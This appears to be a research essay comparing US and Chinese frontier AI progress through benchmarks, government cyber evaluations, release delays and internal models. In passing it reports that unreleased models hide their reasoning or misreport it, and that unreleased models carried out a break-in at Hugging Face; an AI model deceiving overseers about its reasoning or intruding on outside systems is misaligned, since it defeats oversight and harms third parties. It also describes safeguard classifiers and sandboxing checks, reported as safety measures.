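| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

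For each of the two models whose developer made its own comparison, that comparison gives the shortest gap. The longest gaps come from CAISI's broad assessment and the one exercise that requires a model to work through a long chain of steps.

### Kimi K3's hacking tests

The government results for K3 come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two exercises.

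ExploitBench contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the program and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target computer. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

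The other exercise, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven out of ten.

These large differences don't necessarily mean a long delay. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published two weeks earlier, gives ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, so K3 was not far below American models released in April and May. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one report and 24% in the other. American scores on this test nearly doubled between GPT-5.5 and the July leaders, and when progress is that fast, a model only a few months behind can score less than half as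 high as the leaders.

The testers also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which would have blocked many of the tasks. K3 had no safeguards that blocked them. The 76.2% is a fair measure of what the American models can do, but ordinary customers get versions that block much of this work.

### Whether the tests are public

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, because the questions and answers are online. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, their models should do worse on unpublished tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit that pattern, with one important exception.

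| Benchmark | Availability | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

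DeepSeek's model is close to Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks and 14 to 17 points behind on the other three. But the hacking puzzles are public, as is ExploitBench, where K3 did badly, so secret test questions can't fully explain the gaps. The tests with large gaps are also harder for every model, which makes the effects of secrecy and difficulty hard to separate.

CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones where DeepSeek did worst, while DeepSeek could choose what to put in its technical report.

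Artificial Analysis provided a second test of this explanation when it rebuilt its index. In September, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the index's weight. Version 5, launched on October 27, raised this to 60%. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one immediately grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored only 32, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

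A jump from 3 to 12 points overnight can only be due to the change of tests. But the new tests are more difficult as well as more private. The largest reported difference was on a set of scientific research tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Those tasks have 15% of the weight in the new index:

(63 − 13) × 0.15 = 7.5 points

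This single test accounts for 30% of the 25-point gap between the two models. Artificial Analysis does not describe it as private, so difficulty may matter at least as much as secrecy here.

The other new benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, is private. It tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Opus 5.5 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly below the DeepSeek model, so American models can also do poorly on unseen tests.

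### Tuning to benchmarks

A developer can tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by training it on similar tasks and choosing settings that suit the benchmark. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects Moonshot did this with K3. He wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3 was near the top on the usual tests but brittle in a way that suggested tuning. Clark's company competes with Moonshot, and he gave no measurements. Mowshowitz has no such conflict of interest and thinks the scores modestly overstate K3's abilities. He notes that Moonshot ran every test at the model's maximum effort setting, which usually takes many more tokens than the American models use on similar tests.

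Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also probably made K3 look better than it is. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 test vision or agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and none test hacking, advanced mathematics or work with very long documents. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

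Tuning can't easily explain all of K3's strong results, because it scored well on tests from several independent organisations and Arena's users write their own questions. But a developer can still train a model to produce attractive answers, so Arena is better evidence of what people like than of which models can solve the hardest problems. Lambert attributed K3's results to its laboratory's skill at building models, and thought that distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, had contributed relatively little.

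scaling01 offers a reasonable way to reconcile the two indexes. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 58% of its index's weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents. scaling01 considers this a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. K3 could then be almost level with the American models for ordinary paid work and five months behind on a broader range of problems.

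### Choice of domain

Chinese models' results have been uneven across subjects for some time. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93% to 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 74%. The apparent American lead therefore ranged from none to large, depending on the subject tested.

The lag extends beyond hacking, which has been prominent in government evaluations because governments worry about it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, so its other domains must have made the overall gap longer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3's early results were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found open-weight models about seven months behind in a test of visual reasoning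 that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

K3 matched Fable 5 in at least one demanding area, writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. That skill is useful for AI research.

Most of the weak results come from long, difficult tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short tasks but almost seven months behind on its network attack exercise. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of these exercises. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

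### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show how much they differ. On three mathematics competitions in CAISI's suite, GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on all three, although Opus 4.6 was well ahead overall. Its largest lead over Opus 4.6, 97% to 92%, was on a competition with only 30 problems, where a single answer is worth more than three percentage points.

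Small differences between scores near 100% can also hide large differences in ability. Going from 97% to 99% triples the odds of a correct answer, from about 32:1 to 99:1. That is nearly 200 points on CAISI's scale, the same as the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

This is the main reason to be cautious about gaps expressed as a percentage, such as the AI Index's 2.7% and Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%. They depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On October 9, China Daily was reporting a gap of 3%. By the end of that month, the new Artificial Analysis index implied one of 21%:

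(58 − 46) ÷ 58 ≈ 21%

No Chinese model had become worse in those three weeks.

### Weak elicitation of open models

Comparisons would overstate the lag if testers failed to get the best performance out of Chinese models. Getting that performance, which testers call elicitation, includes finding good instructions, tools and settings. UK AISI acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise them.

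Test setup can noticeably change a model's scores. CAISI used a special instruction that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. Evaluators who don't know about such an instruction would underrate the model.

CAISI guarded against this by running the Chinese models with their developers' recommended settings and by reproducing some of the developers' published scores to check its setup. To test whether its limit on computing effort affected the results, UK AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks. The Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

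The K3 results are less certain because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the two institutes to a selection of evaluations, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. Even if better elicitation had added ten percentage points to K3's result, the model would have been about level with GPT-5.5 and 34 points below the leaders. Correcting for weak elicitation could plausibly shorten the measured lag by a month or two, but is unlikely to remove it.

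### October to December 2026

The newest comparisons suggest that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On October 16, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, at the long end of the range UK AISI gave in July.

The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also grew after the change of tests. On December 8, according to Huxiu, American companies held the top ten places. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The best Chinese model, which the Shanghai company MiniMax had released five days earlier as M4, scored 47. Since late October, the best American score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

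Huxiu contrasts this with a gap of 4 points in January. That exaggerates the change, because the January figure comes from an older version of the index with easier tests. The growth from 12 to 18 points is a better measure, because both figures come from version 5.

Timing explains part of it. Mowshowitz writes that a Chinese laboratory looks a day further behind every day until its next release, when it seems to catch up. K3's flattering comparisons came in the week of its release, while the December ranking came after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models between late October and early December. An average over many releases, like Epoch AI's, is less sensitive to release dates than a single ranking.

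It is also hard to say how many months 18 points represent, because the calculation requires a long record of older models' scores and Version 5 is too new to have one. The best American score rose by 7 points in about six weeks. At that rate, gaining 18 points would have taken less than four months, but the pace was probably unusual, so the real figure is likely longer. Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index alongside Version 5 to track models on one continuous scale.

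The Chinese models' price advantage has narrowed too. In July, K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

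## The argument that unreleased models make the US lead larger

Public rankings include only models that people outside the lab can test. If American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release their best models, the rankings understate the American lead.

Acharya and Delaney made this argument in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 essay for the commentary site AI Frontiers. They wrote that companies spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before releasing them. Their main example was an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month but planned to hold the olympiad model back for much longer.

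They expected the difference between internal and public models to grow. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers helps its owner build the next model, and selling access to it gives competitors the same help. Companies might therefore never release some of their most important systems. Google's engineers, for example, already had a coding assistant that outsiders could not use.

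Acharya and Delaney called these hidden models America's greatest technological advantage, but thought it would be easy to lose. A spy who copied an internal model would get the newest one, rather than a released model that is already months old, and the hidden part of the lead would disappear without any change in the rankings. Google had put its protection for Gemini 2.5 at the second of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. The first level is enough to stop hobby hackers, and the fifth should stop the most capable attackers in the world.

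The essay mainly argues for government oversight of internal models. It doesn't estimate the US lead over China or how long Chinese laboratories hold back their own models.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues more generally that the US and Chinese governments and their companies have little reason to disclose their progress, so outsiders often learn how the two countries compare only when a new model reveals it. Its first example is DeepSeek's R1, which showed in January 2025 that the gap was narrower than many people had thought. Its second is Anthropic's Mythos, which suggested the opposite in 2026 and which some people in China called a "reverse DeepSeek".

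### Adding release delays to the public gap

Suppose an American laboratory first has a model at time *a* and releases it after a delay of *d*(US). A Chinese laboratory first has an equally good model at time *c* and releases it after a delay of *d*(China). The two gaps are then:

actual gap = c − a

public gap = (c + d(China)) − (a + d(US))

Combining the two equations gives:

actual gap = public gap + d(US) − d(China)

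If the public gap is six months, the American laboratory waits four months and the Chinese one waits two weeks, the actual gap is:

6 + 4 − 0.5 = 9.5 months

The table below uses the same relation to show the effect of American laboratories waiting longer to release their models. It assumes that the Chinese laboratory is always nine and a half months behind and waits two weeks to release its own model.

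| American release delay (months) | Actual gap (months) | Public gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0 |

In the last row the two models come out on the same day, and a ranking would show parity. A shrinking public gap can therefore mean that Chinese laboratories are catching up or that American ones are waiting longer, and release dates alone can't distinguish the two. (The table assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American releases. If it does, a longer American delay would also slow the Chinese laboratory down.)

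A model that its developer never releases has no release date, so the calculation excludes it. The public may still know about it. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations, so scaling01 was able to include it in a comparison with Chinese models. But if a developer tells nobody about a model, public data cannot show that it exists.

The start of the delay is also hard to date, because laboratories use early versions of a model while they are still improving it. Counting from the first internal version to the final release overstates the delay, because the better, finished model did not exist at the start.

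### Known release delays

Few release delays have a documented start and end.

| Model | In the laboratory by | Released | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | At least 3.8 months | Both dates documented |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 20, 2025 | December 2025, if GPT-5.2 was its successor | About 5 months | Start documented, end inferred |
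| Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 1.4 months | Both dates documented |
| Claude Mythos Preview, to the public | February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026, counting Fable 5 as its equivalent | 3.5 months | Dates documented, equivalence inferred |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | June 9, 2026 | Unknown | Release documented |
| Leading Chinese models | Unknown | Various dates | Perhaps a few weeks | Assumed |

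The olympiad model's delay is the longest in the table, but also one of the least certain. Alexander Wei, who led the work at OpenAI, said the company did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability "for many months", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that his colleague Jerry Tworek thought a release by the end of 2025 was possible.

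GPT-5.2 fits that schedule. It launched in December, according to TechInformed, and OpenAI described it as its strongest model yet for scientific and mathematical work. But that description doesn't link GPT-5.2 to the olympiad model. Tworek had promised a "much better version" for the public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. If GPT-5.2 was that version, part of the five months went into improving the model, so the delay for a model of the same quality was shorter than five months.

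The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, says staff began using an early version on February 24. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to sell to everyone. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity only. For 15 weeks after February 24, Anthropic had a model well beyond anything it sold to the public.

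Fable 5 ended that period, at least for most kinds of work. It is a version of a newer model that Anthropic called its most capable yet, so it was probably somewhat better than Mythos Preview in the areas Anthropic left unrestricted. Therefore, 3.5 months is an upper estimate of how long the public waited for a model as good as the one staff had in February.

No leading Chinese lab seems to have published when it first used a model internally. People who think the hidden US lead is large usually assume that Chinese labs release models within weeks of completing them. For each additional month that Chinese labs wait, the actual gap is a month smaller than these people estimate.

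If Chinese models are delayed by two weeks and American models by 3.5 months, as Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI's average public gap of seven months becomes an actual gap of ten. That is probably too high as an average, because a table like this one tends to include models that a company announced long before selling them, or whose history it published in unusual detail. Models released soon after they are finished tend to be left out. Mythos Preview was also exceptional for Anthropic, which had never before published a system card for a model without putting it on general sale.

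### Public versions with abilities removed

A laboratory can also release a model on time but keep part of its ability from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, is available only to a small number of vetted partners.

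Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, or work that would speed up frontier AI development. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The public therefore got hacking abilities no better than those of Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as building attacks from known flaws.

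The outer safeguards on the public versions of American models would make the US lead in hacking look smaller if testers left them on. The British and American government testers switched them off when they compared these models with Kimi K3.

The restriction on AI development matters more for the future of the lead. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. The classifier is narrow and covers work such as designing AI chips or building the software for very large training runs. A rival that needs help with those tasks can't easily get it from Fable 5, while Anthropic's own engineers can use Mythos 5.

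### What non-public models have achieved

Some of the strongest evidence about unreleased models comes from their results. In October 2026 OpenAI used unreleased models to prove the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. OpenAI found the proof on October 18, translated it into the proof-checking language Lean the next day, and published it on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

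On December 2 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator, a rule that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space in a linear way, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. In a five-page paper, an internal version of Claude constructed an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the work. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

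In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models also carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

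Unlike the questions in public benchmarks, these problems had no known answers that a developer could have trained a model on. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows that by October 18 at the latest, OpenAI had a model capable of finding it, regardless of when it releases one as good to the public.

These proofs are much less useful for measuring a lead in months. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much compute the successful one needed. A public model might have found the same proof with the same compute and expert help. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a large lead there may not carry over to other work. Comparing the two countries would also require knowing what Chinese laboratories' internal models can prove.

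More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies' internal models were far more powerful than the released ones. With that many sources, it is hard to dismiss the idea that a difference exists. But the report gives no scores or dates, and models are improving so quickly that "far more powerful" could describe a lead of three months or a year.

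### Why American delays may grow

American companies most often cite safety as their reason for withholding models. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a check it had never done before. Later models seem to have raised harder problems. Mills reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources say some of those models hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it.

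OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Under one proposal, outsiders would get some of the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which suggests it does not see permanent secrecy as a solution.

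Government review could add to the delays. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in late June that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says Fable 5's general release was on June 9, so it is unclear what remained to be decided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed letting the government block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. Blocking releases would lengthen American release delays, while blocking internal use or training would reduce the actual lead.

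Competition, however, discourages companies from delaying releases, because a company that holds back a model on its own risks losing customers to a rival with a similar one. TechInformed cites a Reuters report that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 and moved staff from other projects to speed up GPT-5.2, because Google had released Gemini 3. Long delays are therefore more likely if the leading American laboratories all face the same rule or agree to wait.

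### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for laws that would slow frontier AI development and described several steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. These measures affect the US lead differently.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause is to last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause delayed some launches, but in his statement Amodei doesn't say which ones or by how much. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 as recently as November 9.

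The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start from November to January, and that Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then. The six weeks apply to pretraining, although Johnson presents them as a delay to a release. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

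| Step | Effect on the actual gap | Effect on the public gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing general release | None directly | Smaller |
| Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks | Smaller | Smaller, once the model would have come out |
| Limiting internal use of one finished model | Smaller later, if research slows | Little at first |
| Waiting 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Smaller later, if research slows | Little at first |

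Only the pause in general release adds to a hidden lead. The other steps slow Anthropic down, which may matter less for the United States as a whole, because the actual gap depends on whichever American laboratory develops a model first. If OpenAI is about level with Anthropic and doesn't slow down, the national lead will hardly change. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

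The six-week pretraining delay is a fifth of Epoch AI's average public gap of seven months. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

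Lifland's estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. The company can improve its methods in smaller experiments and start the large run with a better design. Amodei agrees that this will recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". Amodei was writing about one model and Lifland about when AI reaches a dangerous level, so their statements are not directly comparable. Still, Amodei clearly expects a larger effect than two to three days, which is only 5–7% of six weeks.

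Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also made its models harder to steal. Having fewer people work on new models could reduce the actual lead, but better security would protect what remains of it from the kind of theft that worried Acharya and Delaney.

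### Using hidden models for AI research

A release delay by itself adds a fixed number of months to the lead. It could add more over time if a laboratory uses its unreleased model to build the next one faster while its rivals have to work with older models.

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on this kind of use. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, though running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

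Research didn't necessarily become twice as fast during the seven-month doubling, because people still have to choose which tasks to give an agent, and someone has to check the result or redo the work when it fails. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. When a project needs both kinds of work, the tasks AI does poorly limit how much time it can save overall. Research speed also depends on the compute available for experiments, which a more capable assistant doesn't increase.

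Estimates for Anthropic show a similar difference between output and progress. In an internal survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold, according to Quartz (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a speed-up from AI alone:

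2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. The same conversion gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4.

What matters for the US lead is the difference between the two countries' speeds, because Chinese laboratories use AI in their research too. Suppose AI makes an American laboratory 1.7 times as fast and a Chinese one, with older models, 1.3 times as fast. (The 1.3 is only an assumption.) Over a four-month release delay, the American lead would grow by:

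(1.7 − 1.3) × 4 = 1.6 months

The result is measured in months of progress at the pace research would have without AI. If the Chinese laboratory got the same speed-up, the lead would not grow.

This effect seems to be recent. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's unusually large gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said that the models available to them at the time had not helped significantly. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that staff initially credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but that these claims did not hold up. Anthropic also judged that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. By November, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic as a whole was progressing at about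 that speed, mostly because of AI.

Amodei's 14-day waiting period is meant to slow this process. According to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström considers two weeks absurdly short. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

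Lifland has estimated the effects, and so have Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
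| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The later milestones are delayed by more than one waiting period because the rule applies to each new model. The delays are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress.

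If a 60-day waiting rule applied only to American laboratories, it could set them back about four months in the race to superintelligence, more than half the average public gap. Lifland favours a slowdown lasting many years, but thinks the US lead is "nowhere near that long" and that such a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

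## The argument that the US lead is no larger, or smaller

Few people doubt that American laboratories have unreleased models, but sceptics of a large hidden lead dispute how far ahead those models are, what Chinese laboratories have not released, and how much a lead matters if rivals can steal it or few people can use it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. But he also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

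Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in AP's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Only "narrow" describes the lead's current size, since even a large lead could be fragile and disappear by next year.

| Claim | What it would change, if true |
|---|---|
| American laboratories release models soon after finishing them | The actual gap is close to the public one |
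| Impressive internal results come mostly from heavy use of compute | The actual gap is smaller than those results suggest |
| Chinese laboratories also hold back models | The actual gap is smaller |
| China restricts the release of its best models | The public gap grows, with no change in the actual gap |
| Rivals steal models or copy methods | The actual gap shrinks when that happens |
| Cheap Chinese models are in wide use | Mainly the importance of the gap |

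### How long American laboratories wait

Long release delays are not new. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis analysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing training GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. They put the delay for Claude Mythos at 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026 and counting Fable 5 as the public version.

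If those two models were typical, the American delay fell by 104 days, or 3.4 months. If Chinese delays didn't change, the actual gap would then have narrowed by 3.4 months more than the public gap did, whereas a growing hidden lead would have made it narrow by less. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and the delays for o3 and OpenAI's olympiad model, about four and five months, fall between theirs. The known cases don't show delays getting longer between 2023 and the summer of 2026. A constant delay makes every public gap too small by the same amount, so it can't explain why the public gap shrank.

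Competition gives laboratories a strong reason to release their models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current period of AI agents, down from every 120 days in the previous period and 213 days in the one before that. But frequent releases don't prove that delays are short, because a laboratory could release a model every seven weeks after using each one internally for five months.

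Competition also can't speed up a release that a government forbids. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. The public therefore waited somewhat longer for lasting access to a model of this class than Fable 5's release date suggests.

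The argument from competition fits the years up to mid-2026 fairly well, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models.

### Unfinished models and expensive results

Developers spend part of the delay before release finishing the model. An early version may solve harder problems than any public model but follow instructions unreliably or cost too much to run for millions of customers.

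Measuring release delays from different starting points can bias a comparison between countries. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each spend two months refining a working model and one month preparing its release. Someone who counts the American delay from the first working version and the Chinese delay from the finished one will get three months and one month, and will overstate the American lead by two months. This mistake is easy to make because leaks and announcements about early versions come mostly from American companies.

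Internal results can also reflect how much compute a laboratory spent on a problem. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Repeated attempts can make a laboratory's model look much further ahead than it is. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. To succeed 95% of the time on a single attempt, it would have to be about 1,300 points stronger on the scale CAISI uses to compare models. The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on that scale was 460 points.

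Making many attempts works best where a computer can pick out the correct answer, as with mathematical proofs. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail 300 times for the same reason.

Heavy spending is still an American advantage, because a country with more chips can make more attempts. But it is an advantage in compute, and counting it again as a lead in models would exaggerate the gap between the two countries.

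### What Chinese laboratories may be holding back

Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have some closed models and some open-weight ones. Lambert notes in Interconnects that Alibaba used to offer its largest models only through its cloud service. In May 2026, JPMorganChase observed that more Chinese companies were keeping their advanced systems behind paid interfaces, partly because open models earn less.

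Testers can pay to use a closed model once it is released, so it counts in the public gap. Only comparisons limited to open-weight models leave it out. In late October, such a comparison on the Artificial Analysis index would have understated China's best public model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 14 points.

There is little dated evidence of strong Chinese models that outsiders cannot use at all. What exists comes from July 2026:

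- On July 8, Reuters reported talks between Chinese officials and technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, "including those yet to be released". Three people familiar with the talks described them, but the report has no details of the unreleased models.
- Moonshot presented K3 on July 16, the day before President Xi Jinping opened a major AI conference in Shanghai. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, thought the timing was probably no coincidence. Moonshot could have finished K3 earlier and waited, or hurried to meet the date. It promised the weights for July 27.
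- That weekend, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, was coming soon.

Any active laboratory has a next model in development, so none of this shows that China has a secret model to match the best American ones. Some evidence suggests it doesn't. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said publicly that China needs to develop its own. Zhou benefits from such worries because he sells security products, but his remark would be odd if a Chinese laboratory were known to have an equivalent.

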